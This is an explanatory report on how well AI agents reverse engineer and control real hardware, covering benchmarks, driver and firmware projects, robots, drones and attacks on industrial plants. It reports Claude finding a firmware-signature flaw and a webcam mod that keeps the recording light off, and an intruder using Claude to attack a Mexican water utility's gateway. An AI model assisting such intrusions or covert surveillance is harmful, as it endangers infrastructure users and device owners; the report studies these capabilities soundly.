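*Reveree* divides reverse engineering into eight stages and records which ones each run reaches, because a final score doesn't show whether an agent failed at the start or just before the end. It tests nine models, none newer than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 88 public puzzles in which an agent has to recover secret text from a program. The table shows results for the harder of its two puzzle collections.

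| Stage reached | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Disassembled or decompiled the program | 64% | 82% |
| Understood the relevant branches | 54% | 54% |
| Recognised the main algorithm | 76% | 46% |
| Stated what a valid input must satisfy | 49% | 19% |
| Built a program to find the answer | 81% | 54% |

Agents in failed runs looked at the code at least as often as those in successful runs but were much less likely to work out what it did. They also tended to repeat commands and reread the whole program, while agents in successful runs switched from reading the code to writing their own program that could find the answer. For the lamp, the equivalent would be to stop studying the checksum routine and write a script that generates valid messages.

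More resources rarely fixed these failures. Raising the budget from $3 to $5 per puzzle fixed 14% of Opus 4.7's failures that had run out of money, and other adjustments fixed between 10% and 15%. *Reveree* concludes that the models lacked competence, not time or money. But on SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol improved greatly with more reasoning. *Reveree*'s budget increase was small and its models were older, so their limits may not apply to current models.

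Some successes also involved memory. Given the descriptions of the easier puzzles but not the programs, Opus 4.7 produced the exact secret for 7.4% of them. On the harder collection, none of the models tested this way recalled a complete answer. When the harder puzzles were renamed, GPT-5 solved 70% of the ones it had previously solved. The drop overstates the effect of names, because GPT-5 had only one new attempt at each puzzle and would have failed some by chance anyway.

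### From the binary to the device

These results make it more likely that a strong agent could recover most of the lamp's private interface from its firmware. If the firmware is as readable as SRE-Bench's and the agent has generous resources, the lack of a published manual would be only a weak barrier.

Every lock in SRE-Bench can be opened, because the designers made sure their own program could open it. A real device that accepts only signed firmware may have no such solution, because the maker's private key isn't in the binary. SRE-Bench shows that agents can find intended ways past an invented chip's authentication, but not how often real devices have such weaknesses.

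The benchmark's "full control" also means full privileges on an emulated chip. Nothing physical moves or lights up, so the test doesn't reach the Control level of achievement, which requires a reliable physical result. A binary doesn't show whether the lamp's LEDs work, what is in front of them or how bright the desk becomes.

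## What have AI agents done with real devices?

Since August 2025, people using AI have connected to an unfamiliar robot, replaced the program that manages a discontinued router, altered a webcam's firmware and written drivers for unsupported hardware. The AI often took hours to do work that would take people days or months. However, it always had the real device to work with, and it usually had a correct reference to check its results against, such as the maker's own app. In most cases, a person also noticed when it made mistakes.

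### A robot dog

For Project Fetch, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its staff into a team with Claude and a team without. Each team had a day to work through eight tasks with a robot. They first drove it with its manufacturer's controller. Then they had to connect their own computers, read the camera and the lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program for steering the robot. The last tasks were to make the robot track its position, recognise a beach ball and bring it back without a person steering.

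The team with Claude completed seven tasks and the other team six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude still had no connection at lunchtime and didn't get usable lidar data until near the end of the day. The organisers also gave that team a hint, without which the gap would probably have been wider.

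The team without Claude finished its steering program sooner, but that program showed only occasional still images, while the other team's showed live video. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. With only two teams, differences between their members may explain part of the results. The team without Claude may also have been slower than a team of outsiders, because its members normally used Claude every day.

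In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 attempted most of these tasks alone and was many times faster than either human team. Claude Opus 4.1, the model that helped the 2025 team, had failed on its own because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

| Measure | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
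| All five timed tasks | Not completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, approved Claude's commands and told it when to start the next task. Plugging in the laptop may have solved part of the problem, because the human teams had lost time choosing among several ways to connect. Even so, Claude did nearly all the work that had taken people hours.

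The robot was a commercial product that people had discussed widely online, so Opus 4.7 could have learned a good deal about it in training. The model's speed is evidence that an agent can quickly sort good information from bad, but not that an agent could control a robot nobody had written about.

### A discontinued router

Apple's discontinued AirPort routers are a harder case. Owners need an Apple program to change the settings, and Apple is ending support for that program on its newest operating systems. *You Bought It, They Bricked It* (Humphries, 2026) describes using OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.5, to recover the private protocol between the program and the routers and to write a replacement program.

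Humphries first asked Codex to reconstruct Apple's program from its binary. This went badly. Much of the code only drew buttons and windows, and it was hard to connect any piece of it to something the router did. Humphries then treated the running program as the specification, and the work became a cycle:

1. Humphries operated Apple's program by hand and recorded the screen, a description of the visible controls, and the network traffic. Codex matched each action with the messages that followed it. Because the traffic was encrypted, Codex also had to study parts of the program to make the recordings readable.
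2. Codex formed a hypothesis about what the messages meant and wrote it as working software, which could send messages and predict replies.
3. Codex used the new software to repeat a recorded task on a real router, starting from known settings.
4. A comparison program checked the resulting messages against those from Apple's program. It ignored harmless differences, such as the time of day, and reported the rest. Codex then revised its hypothesis and tried again.

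Codex repeated this cycle about 870 times. It relied on the comparison program to check the replacement, but that program could be wrong too. When setting up a new router, Apple's program sent a group of settings together, while the replacement sent the same settings in three parts. Codex judged the two equivalent, and nothing in the recordings had shown that the grouping mattered. The router rejected the three-part version, and Codex had to correct both the replacement and the comparison.

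The software matched every recording from the first router but failed on an older model, which used a substantially different version of the protocol. Humphries bought four more devices and made new recordings. The finished collection held roughly 57,000 messages from six models and four firmware versions, covering about 184 operations and 144 settings. Codex wrote about 50,000 lines of code, including 650 tests.

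The replacement can find a router, log in, change the settings that Apple's program offers, restart the router and erase its disk. It can also install firmware, but only if Apple has signed it. The tests did not include one type of internet connection and covered only a small fraction of the possible network configurations.

Codex had a lot of help. It could imitate Apple's program and test on real routers, and Humphries gave it earlier public code that could read and write individual settings in the older protocol. A person chose what to record, noticed what the recordings had missed, checked the comparison program and inspected the code. When Codex left a router in an unusable state, someone had to reset it by hand. Some experiments made routers broadcast poorly secured Wi-Fi networks.

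Humphries estimates that repeating the recovery with the finished method would take four to five days of human work, and that a manual effort would take months. The lower estimate leaves out the time spent discovering the method and the work done by the models, which processed billions of tokens. The method could still save a lot of time, because people mostly collect evidence and check results, while the agent does the slow work in between.

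### Five accessories

Schlarp (2026), in *Everything I own, owned*, started mainly with firmware, whereas Humphries started with recordings of an official program. Schlarp, a senior security engineer according to TechRadar's *Amazon security engineer hacks PC accessories with Claude Opus*, chose five accessories within reach of his desk. For each one, he gave Claude Opus 5 the maker's firmware and update program, let it communicate with the device, and asked it to document everything the device could do.

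| Accessory | Claude's working time | Prompts | Broad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam | 3.7 hours | 33 | Altered firmware that keeps the recording light off |
| Monitor | 1.2 hours | 13 | A way to remove an annoying reminder, not yet installed |
| Microphone | 4.2 hours | 32 | A control page for settings in a private interface |
| Video-capture adapter | 1.5 hours | 10 | A working firmware updater |
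| Wi-Fi light | 2.4 hours | 10 | Altered firmware that changes the light's name |

The work took about 13 hours and 98 prompts in total, including prompts that only told Claude to continue. Schlarp started the work on the video-capture adapter before going to bed and found the updater finished in the morning. He didn't install the altered monitor firmware because the monitor was expensive, so it's unknown whether that change works. He reported his findings to the manufacturers.

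The Wi-Fi light is the closest real counterpart to the invented desk lamp. It was also the only one of the five devices with meaningful protection against altered firmware, since it accepts only updates signed by its maker. Claude found a flaw that let Schlarp get around this check, so signing protects a device only as well as the software that verifies the signature. An agent that analyses a device's interface may also discover that the device can be controlled with less authority than its maker intended to require.

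The 13 hours cover only the time Claude was working, not Schlarp's reading and testing over two weeks of evenings or the expertise he needed to know what to ask for. Most, but not all, of the documents and scripts Claude produced have worked on the real hardware. Schlarp concludes that hardware is now almost universally open to tinkering, but five consumer accessories are weak evidence for that, particularly since Claude could get the firmware for all of them. A device with unreadable firmware, or one that checks its firmware every time it starts, could take much longer.

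### Replacing a missing driver

Old hardware often has a working driver for one operating system and none for another. The existing driver gives an agent something reliable to copy. Schlarp's *Dragging the Microsoft Surface table from 2008 to 2026 with Claude* describes work on a table-sized touchscreen computer whose cameras detect fingers from below. Microsoft released a driver only for an old 32-bit version of Windows and never published the source code. Schlarp wanted to run Windows 11 on the table but had never written this kind of Windows driver.

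Claude Opus 4.6 first studied the old driver and wrote a specification. It then turned the specification into tests and ran them on the old driver, which passed 95% of them on the first run. The failures exposed mistakes in the specification, and after correcting them Claude had 227 tests. It then wrote a new driver from the specification. Schlarp had set up three virtual computers so that Claude could move the camera hardware between the old and new systems and restart them after crashes. The test system crashed 31 times, and after about five hours overnight, the new driver passed every test.

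The camera images were nevertheless garbled. After Claude fixed that, they were upside down or mirrored compared with the original. Claude missed this because it had never looked at the images. Schlarp noticed both faults. A later review found that 34 of the tests would have passed almost regardless of what the driver returned. Claude had also convinced itself that a correct part of the specification was wrong, then spent hours debugging an unnecessary replacement. The finished driver works with the table's existing software, and the project took four weeknights.

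Another developer has tried to give an agent the kind of visual check that Claude lacked. Udinmwen (2026), in *An AI agent now checks its own driver code*, reports that Justin Schroeder had an agent work on the graphics driver of an old MacBook while watching the laptop's screen through its webcam and a mirror. A camera can reveal faults in the picture that the designer of a test suite didn't think of.

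*Using Artificial Intelligence to reverse engineer hardware* (Schaller, 2026) gives the clearest example of how much it helps an agent to have a working driver to compare against. Schaller bought a film scanner because Linux supported it, then found that the maker had changed the chip inside. Schaller tried to write a driver with Claude, failed, and gave up for a few months. Then another developer described letting an agent operate a Windows computer to collect the data it needed. Schaller did the same, so Claude could run the maker's Windows driver, record its messages to the scanner, and compare them with those from the driver it was writing, where any difference was a possible bug.

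Claude produced a recognisable scan within a few hours and a nearly perfect driver some days later. Schaller thinks improvements to Claude's coding software also helped, so the reference may not fully explain the success. Schaller then had Claude work on the remaining faults in Linux's support for a laptop camera, and the picture was much better by the end of the day. Claude couldn't record that camera's messages, so it relied on settings from the Windows driver.

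Some other driver projects are less informative about undocumented interfaces. For example, TechRadar's *No driver, no problem* describes a Mac driver that Kuber Mehta made with Claude Code for an HP laser printer. HP already offered Windows and Linux drivers, so much of the work may have been translation.

### Apple's graphics chips, with and without AI

Graphics chips are much more complicated than scanners, and people have documented their efforts to write graphics drivers. Asahi Linux, which adapts Linux to Apple's computers, is a useful comparison because it bars contributors from using language models.

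The project needed two pieces of software for the graphics chip in Apple's M1 computers. One translates a program's drawing requests into instructions for the chip. The other, the kernel driver, manages the chip's memory and passes it work. *Tales of the M1 GPU* (Asahi Lina, 2022) reports that Alyssa Rosenzweig started work on the translation software with Dougall Johnson in 2021 and drew a triangle in less than a month. Rosenzweig could test this work on macOS using Apple's kernel driver.

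Asahi Lina began the second piece in April 2022 and spent the first couple of months on a tool for recording how macOS communicates with the chip. The chip has its own processor and firmware, and the driver controls it by filling in more than 100 data structures. The start-up data alone has almost 1,000 fields. The firmware doesn't check what it receives, so a mistake can crash it, and recovering takes a full restart. Asahi Lina ran experiments from a second computer so that she could quickly restart the Mac and try again.

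The final version of the kernel driver drew its first cube on September 24, 2022, and ran a full desktop a few days later. The kernel driver had taken a little under six months, and the two pieces together had taken well over a year. By November, the software passed more than 96% of the tests for OpenGL ES 3.0, a common graphics standard.

Four years later, two developers used AI agents to write a graphics driver for Apple's M4 chip in about a month, according to *Нейросеть за месяц помогла написать графический драйвер для Mac M4* (Antipov, 2026). Their project, Gravity Linux, split from Asahi Linux over the ban on language models. Like Asahi Lina, the developers recorded how macOS used the chip and ran their own experiments. Agents based on Codex and Claude did much of the repetitive work, such as comparing memory contents, trying to reproduce the chip's commands and writing parts of the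 driver. The developers stepped in when agents pursued the wrong idea, got stuck on minor problems or misdiagnosed a fault.

The driver passes all the OpenGL ES 3.0 tests and runs Minecraft at about 200 frames per second. The system around it is unfinished. In the September 2026 release, the computer couldn't sleep and sometimes failed to shut down. *Distro With an Expiry Date?* (Rudra, 2026) reports that the project intends to get its driver work into the main Linux kernel. Cody Ho, one of the two developers, expects the driver to need serious testing, rewriting and human review first.

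The difference between a month and more than a year is not a fair measure of AI's speed, because Gravity Linux could build on years of published work about Apple's earlier chips. The models had probably seen much of that work in training. Knowledge of earlier chips helps people too. When Apple changed the part that manages USB ports, volunteers found that the new one had almost the same registers behind a different connection, according to Asahi Linux's *Progress Report* (2026) for August.

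Asahi Linux's recent work on the M3 chip is a fairer comparison, since its volunteers also had the earlier findings. Asahi Linux's February 2026 *Progress Report* said the M3's graphics design differed significantly from that of the M1 and M2, and named two volunteers who were working it out. By September, Asahi Linux officially supported M3 computers, but Calligeros (2026), in *M2*, warned users not to expect fast 3D graphics yet. For the M4, AppleInsider's *Initial basic M4 support coming to Linux 7.4* (2026) described code from an Asahi developer that could do little more than start the computer. Asahi Linux's November 2026 *Progress Report* described new support for the M4 Pro, M4 Max and M5 that got only as far as a text screen.

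Gravity Linux was clearly ahead of Asahi Linux on M4 graphics. AI probably explains a good part of that lead, although nobody has measured how much. Asahi's volunteers also support many more computers and spend time meeting the main kernel's standards, so graphics for the newest chip was only one of their jobs.

Both groups also had to work around Apple's protections. From the M4 onward, macOS will not run without a protected component that controls memory, and this disabled the tool that Asahi Linux used for recording. Ho wrote a new tool, while Asahi Linux repaired its own by imitating the protected environment, using findings from the project's early days. In both cases, people had to restore the ability to observe macOS, which the rest of the work depended on.

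### What each agent had to work with

None of these projects measured itself on the scale from Identify to Adapt, so the last column below is an interpretation of the results.

| Case | Prior documentation | Physical access | Oracle | Human help | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot dog, team with Claude | Software library and online notes, some wrong | Yes | Sensor data and the robot's movements | Four people led the work | Control with a person steering, otherwise Command |
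| Robot dog, Opus 4.7 alone | The same | Yes, by laptop | Sensor data and the robot's movements | Connected the laptop and approved commands | Command |
| AirPort routers | Partial code for the older protocol | Six routers | Apple's program and the routers | Chose evidence, checked comparisons, reset routers | Control of settings |
| Five accessories | Makers' firmware and update programs | Yes | The devices | 98 prompts from a security engineer | Command |
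| Touchscreen table | Old driver without source code | Yes | Old driver and 227 tests | Built the test system and noticed faulty pictures | Control |
| Film scanner | Public driver for an older version | Yes | Maker's Windows driver | Suggested the method and checked scans | Control |
| M4 graphics chip | Published work on earlier chips | Yes | macOS and public graphics tests | Two developers redirected agents | Control, in an unfinished system |
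| M1 graphics chip, people only | No manual from Apple | Yes | macOS and public graphics tests | People did everything | Control |

Control is an easier task for most of these devices than for the robot dog. A router setting stays where the software puts it, and a scanner repeats the same movement each time, but the robot dog's beach ball can roll away. Most of the projects that reached Control with an agent used devices whose results a program can check exactly.

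No agent in the table reached Adapt. When the replacement AirPort software failed on an older router, a person bought more hardware and made new recordings. Adapting was also hard in the human project, where supporting a second version of Apple's graphics firmware required over 100 changes to the data structures. An agent might be able to make such changes alone if it could still run the official software, but none of these projects tested that.

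The table also lacks a device with no official software, no obtainable firmware and no notes. Schaller went months without progress despite having the scanner on hand throughout, which suggests that such a device would be much harder. The agent could send messages to the scanner, but it had no correct messages to compare them with.

All the cases also involved physical access. Someone had to plug in a cable, press a reset button or buy another router. An intruder's agent that reached a device over a network might have nobody to do this, so a single bad message could end its work.

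### The failures nobody publishes

People usually write about projects that succeed. If Schaller had never returned to the scanner, there would probably be no public record of those first months with Claude. The successful driver turned out to be redundant, because another programmer had added support for the scanner in the meantime.

Published reports can greatly overstate how often agents succeed if people publish successes more often than failures. Suppose 100 owners ask an agent to write a driver and ten succeed. Eight of those ten publish their results, as does one of the 90 who failed. A reader would find eight successes in nine reports, or 89%, although the true success rate is 10%.

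The published times have the same problem. Schlarp's 13-hour figure comes from five devices on which Claude made progress. He says he worked on several others and reports two more successes, but doesn't say whether any attempt failed. An average that included abandoned projects could be much longer.

Project Fetch is less vulnerable to this, because Anthropic chose the tasks before the human teams started and reported that Claude later failed to retrieve the ball. However, Anthropic sells Claude and chose a task on which it expected the teams to make some progress in a day. Humphries has a different reason to emphasise success, since the paper argues that makers should give owners control of abandoned devices.

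Some successes go unpublished too. A criminal who takes over a device has no reason to explain how, and a company may keep a useful driver to itself. Newer models have also overtaken those used in the published projects. The real success rate could therefore be higher or lower than these stories suggest, but a single working driver proves that an agent can help produce one.

None of the projects with real devices reports how many of all its attempts succeeded, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. The Princeton thesis on phone apps does report this, with success on 39 of 63 private protocols, but its agents had an app to study each time and didn't have to make a physical device do anything.

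## Why is knowing the commands not enough to control a machine?

An agent can recover every message the desk lamp accepts, write each one correctly, and still fail to control the lamp. The lamp may reject messages from an unrecognized sender. If it accepts them, the agent still has to keep the desk at a steady brightness while clouds pass and camera images arrive late. In an industrial plant, someone can also know exactly which number they wrote to a controller without knowing what the machinery will do next.

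### Permission

Reverse engineering can't recover a secret that the device doesn't contain. Anyone who knows how the lamp adds up the bytes can compute the right checksum, but a digital signature also requires a private key that the maker keeps secret. The maker uses this key to compute a signature for a firmware file, and every lamp uses a matching public key to check that the signature fits that exact file. An agent can read the public key in the lamp's firmware and understand every line of the checking code, but neither lets it sign a new file.

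Firmware signing protects a device from replacement software. It doesn't remove flaws from the maker's own software, and a flaw in the code that checks signatures can defeat it, as happened with Schlarp's Wi-Fi light. It also doesn't restrict ordinary commands, so a lamp with signed firmware will still switch off for anyone who sends a message the firmware accepts.

Device credentials, such as passwords and access keys, restrict who can send those commands. They keep out strangers but not someone who has stolen a password, and they don't test whether a command is sensible.

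Help Net Security's August 2026 article *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* describes an intrusion into the network of the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The intruder told Claude to attack the gateway to the industrial equipment. Claude tried to guess the passwords but failed because the utility had chosen decent ones. The industrial security company Dragos found no evidence that the intruder ever saw anything behind the gateway.

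Other controllers accept connections from anyone. Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies believe is linked to Iran has reached exposed controllers in American water and energy systems without exploiting any flaw, because the controllers accepted connections from the vendor's ordinary configuration software. Intruders can also use credentials against a machine's owner, as when one changed the password on an Israeli food producer's central controller and locked the operators out.

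Some household devices take commands only from the maker's cloud server. The phone app sends a request to the server, which checks the owner's account and passes the command on. An agent next to such a device could know its whole protocol and still be unable to pose as the server, because the agent lacks the server's keys.

This protection doesn't stop someone who signs in as the owner, who can then do whatever the owner can. A break-in at the server could expose every lamp the maker has sold. Another way in, such as the service socket under the lamp's base, may bypass the server. The requirement also applies to the owner, who may be unable to use the app if the maker closes the service.

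These cases are too few to show how often agents get past such checks, but they suggest that what an agent can control depends heavily on how the owner set up the device. Testing the agent alone won't measure the effect of that setup.

### Delay, noise and permanent damage

Reliable control depends on feedback, in which the agent acts, measures the result and corrects the error. Delay can ruin this process even when every command and measurement is correct.

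In an invented example, an agent wants to slide a robot gripper 100 millimetres to the right. After each picture, it moves the gripper the full distance that seems to remain. But each picture shows where the gripper was before the latest move.

| Moves made | True position | Position in the picture | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +100 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | +100 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | −100 |
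| 4 | 100 | 200 | −100 |
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | +100 |

The gripper swings between 0 and 200 forever. If the agent corrects only half the apparent error each time, the gripper overshoots to 125 and then settles near 100. The agent could also wait for a new picture before each move. Waiting works for a gripper, which stays where it is, but not for a robot that is falling over.

Sensors are also noisy. If a picture shows the gripper a few millimetres from its true position, the agent will correct an error that doesn't exist. Averaging several pictures gives a better estimate, but collecting them adds to the delay.

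Language models are slow compared with most machinery. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimate that keeping a robot dog upright in real time takes about 83 commands a second. Without extended reasoning, the models they tested managed one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. With a lot of reasoning, a turn typically took 15 to 60 seconds, long enough for a robot walking at half a metre per second to cover 7.5 to 30 metres. Internet connections add to the delay, according to *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website.

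For tests that involved balance, Berman and colleagues paused the simulated world while the model was thinking, so their results show what a model might do if it were fast enough, not what it could do with a real robot today. A model can avoid much of this delay by writing a program that reacts quickly for it, as Claude did when it aligned a laser.

Feedback also helps only if a later move can make up for a bad one. An emulated chip restarts after any mistake, and Humphries could reset a router by hand, but a dropped glass stays broken. Berman and colleagues came close to such an accident when they asked models to walk a real robot dog to a table. Grok 4.1 Fast charged the robot at the table's reflection in a glass door, and the researchers had to stop it. In another run, Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small bin and classed it as safely off to the left, but the robot walked into it, caught a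 leg in it and dragged the bin for a couple of metres.

### Forces, movements and directions

The commands an interface accepts can matter as much as the model that sends them. Berman and colleagues tested twelve models on several robot bodies and varied what the models controlled. At the lowest level, a model set the forces in the joints. At higher levels, it could write a controller program, train a controller by trial and error, or direct a pretrained policy, a separate neural network that turns simple instructions into coordinated movements.

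| What the model controlled | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A humanoid's joints, directly or through a controller it wrote or trained | Stand up from the floor | No model succeeded |
| A robot arm's hand, one movement at a time | 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove | 0% to 5.5% completed |
| The same arm, with a cursor that reports the object and distance at a chosen point | Ten of those tasks | Claude Mythos Preview rose from 6% to 32% |
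| A pretrained policy's proposed arm movements, which the model could accept or change | The 40 kitchen tasks | Far better than direct control, but worse than the policy alone |
| A robot dog's walking speed and direction | Eleven navigation tasks | Best overall score 54 out of 100 |

Mythos Preview was the strongest model overall, but it supervised the arm policy less well than two older Claude models because it too often replaced the policy's good proposals with its own. This tendency was more useful on three new tasks that the policy never completed alone, and Mythos Preview was the only model to solve a significant portion of them.

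In the navigation tasks, the models' main weakness was losing track of where they were. A compass reading helped every model, but most extra visual aids helped little. The models also needed feedback. When they had to plan a whole route from a map and then walk it without a camera, practice helped them all learn a simple L-shaped corridor, but neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 ever finished a harder course, even with twenty practice runs.

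These results matter because an undocumented interface can sit above or below the machine's own controller. If a robot dog's private protocol includes a command to walk forward, an agent that discovers the command can use the maker's balance control. If the agent finds only the registers that set the motor currents, it has to solve the balance problem itself, which makes this interface far harder to use even though it may be no harder to decode.

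### Flying a drone through an office

Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes a harder job, in which a model flies a small drone around an office, uses a photo to find a particular person and follows them. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, divided the job into five sub-tasks and reproduced them in software as a benchmark called Drone-Bench.

| Sub-task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
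| Reconstruct | Turn videos of the office into a 3D model and a map of obstacles |
| Localize | Work out the drone's position on the map from its camera view |
| Navigate | Plan a route between rooms and fly it, correcting for imprecise controls |
| Detect | Find the person in the drone's video |
| Follow | Keep the person in view, at a steady distance, as they move |

Andon Labs wrote a reference solution for each sub-task with help from coding agents, and a model passes if it does at least as well. The solutions represent what AI experts who aren't roboticists can achieve with modern tools. A specialist team might do much better.

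Andon Labs tested 15 models, from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models generally got further on every sub-task. Fable 5 did best, passing four of the five sub-tasks, but no model exceeded about 47% of the reference level on reconstruction. With the real drone, Fable 5 followed a person more closely than the reference program did. But it could not fly between rooms, because errors in its map caused errors in localization and navigation. In one flight, it steered into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

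Fable 5's four passes are also based on its best result from ten simulated runs. On average, it reached the reference level on only three sub-tasks. Across the models tested, average performance trailed the best runs by about six months. The average is more useful for a physical machine because a crash on one bad run may destroy the drone and prevent another attempt.

Anthropic expects models to succeed at the whole job soon after they can reconstruct the room. That is plausible, but small failure rates compound. If each of the five steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would work only 59% of the time. The test was also fairly easy, since the drone flew slowly in a single office with few people. Because it was an ordinary commercial drone, the results concern control more than the discovery of an unknown interface.

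### Robots in November 2026

Newer models have improved quickly. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave models a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times and kept only its notes and code. It then tried the task ten times, each in a different room with different lighting and details.

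OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. The models did much worse with dishes and laundry. Together they got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

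Every model got the robot to its goal every time the task required only walking. This would be a large advance over the July results if the models coordinated the legs themselves, but a modest one if a ready-made controller kept the robot upright.

Simulation also leaves out some of the difficulties of handling real objects. The robotics company XDOF tests models on real two-armed robots, giving them 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done in this test. On a separate test with physical robot arms, the top three models scored between 75 and 79, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) mentions plans to add harder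 tasks.

Language models are still slow and expensive at controlling robots. Playground, a robot-evaluation company, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that the best model finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115. Playground projects that the model's successors would finish about nine in ten of these tasks within a year if progress continues at the pace since September, but only about a quarter at the pace of the past two years.

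### What a valid command does to a plant

Operational technology consists of the computers and controllers that run physical processes, such as water treatment. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) describes its main parts. Sensors measure quantities such as temperature and pressure. Programmable logic controllers read the sensors and send commands to actuators, such as pumps and heaters. Human operators watch the process on screens and change the settings.

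Suppose an agent learns from a manual that writing the number 40 to a controller in an invented dairy sets a valve to 40% open. The agent can't learn from the manual what the valve is connected to. Opening the same model of valve might cool the milk in one dairy and drain the tank in another. Even within one dairy, the effect depends on whether the pump is running, how full the tank is, and how other controllers respond. The controller's reply confirms only that it accepted the number.

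People in the industry call the missing knowledge process comprehension, a nearly complete understanding of how a particular plant works. It's hard to transfer between sites. Cary and Cebul note that a company can make the same product by the same process in two factories with very different control systems. Some safety equipment isn't on the network. A mechanical relief valve, for example, releases excess pressure whatever the controllers are doing.

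Attackers have invested heavily in this knowledge and still failed. Cary and Cebul report that past operations against industrial systems required intruders to spend up to seven months inside the target before acting. In the 2017 TRITON attack, the attackers developed software for the safety system of an oil and gas plant in Saudi Arabia. A mistake in their code put that system into its fail-safe state, which briefly shut the plant down but caused no lasting damage. About 18,000 other sites used the same safety device, but the attackers would have had to modify their software to use it there.

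Even exploring a plant can disrupt it. In 2014, software an intruder was using to gather information reportedly triggered an emergency shutdown by accident. Active protocol inference would carry the same risk.

Complete understanding isn't always necessary, though, because switching something off takes much less knowledge than producing a chosen result. The attackers who blacked out part of Kyiv in 2016 used what they had learned from an earlier attack and filled some of the gaps with automated guesses. The power was off for a few hours, again without lasting damage.

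### Can a model supply the engineering?

Help Net Security's August 2026 article argues that engineering knowledge is "the scarce ingredient" in attacks on industrial machinery, since sending a command to a controller has been easy for years. In its main example, an intruder destroyed the compressors in the Israeli food producer's refrigeration system by changing valve settings, which required knowing how the refrigeration cycle could damage them.

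The article contrasts this with ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants. A programming error made ZionSiphon delete itself before it reached the machinery. This example supports the argument less well, because the developers apparently knew which changes to a water plant would be dangerous. They failed at ordinary programming, and their support for the industrial protocols was incomplete. Strong AI agents are already good at both programming and implementing protocols, so similar attempts could fail less often in future even if models knew no engineering.

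The Monterrey case is the article's evidence that models can supply the scarce knowledge. Before Claude's failed attack on the gateway, the intruder was looking for data to steal and didn't know the gateway existed. Claude recognised it and explained its importance. This helped the intruder, but identifying a gateway takes far less engineering knowledge than predicting how a plant will respond to a command. Because the attack stopped at the gateway, we can't tell from this case whether Claude could have made such predictions.

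Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that Frenos, an industrial security company, tested planning directly. Frenos gave ten AI models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to work out how to reach specific objectives. Three models produced successful plans in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 18% to 32%. Frenos didn't name the models, and its simple setup may have limited their performance.

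However, a plan that works on paper can still fail when carried out. The models also received information about the targets at the start, while real intruders have spent months collecting it.

*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes experiments in an isolated industrial laboratory run by the consulting firm Booz Allen. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios, found their way around unfamiliar systems, and adapted when something blocked them. This is much stronger evidence than a written plan, and it shows that models can reach the Command level on industrial equipment. But moving equipment in a laboratory is easier than producing a precise result in a working plant.

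AI can also reduce the time experts need. In summer 2025, researchers at a US national laboratory used Claude Sonnet 4 and tools they had built for it to re-create attacks on a model of a water treatment plant, so that defenders could study them. The researchers estimated that the work took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. They already understood the plant, so the time saved doesn't show what a novice could do. Security professionals interviewed for Alspach's *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (2026) nevertheless expect AI to make industrial systems much more accessible to attackers without that expertise.

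Controlling a machine takes two kinds of knowledge besides its commands. General engineering, such as how a refrigeration cycle works, is in textbooks, and a language model has probably learned much of it. Local knowledge, such as which valve feeds which tank, may exist only in the plant's drawings, its records and its staff's memories. A model can infer some of this by reading files and monitoring sensor data, and it can keep at this longer than a person would. But it needs access to those files and data, and it can't safely test its guesses by experimenting on a running plant.

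In 2020, Cary and Cebul predicted that machine learning would help skilled attackers fail less often but would do little for unskilled ones. They were thinking of models trained on a plant's own data, which an attacker would first have to steal. Their advice to protect the historian, the database where a plant stores its measurements and commands, still makes sense because local knowledge remains hard to get. But their prediction about unskilled attackers looks too optimistic now that models come with general engineering knowledge.

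### Cooling Tower

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent attempts an attack from start to finish. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range focused on operational technology. As AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains, the model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so the failure revealed little about its ability with industrial systems.

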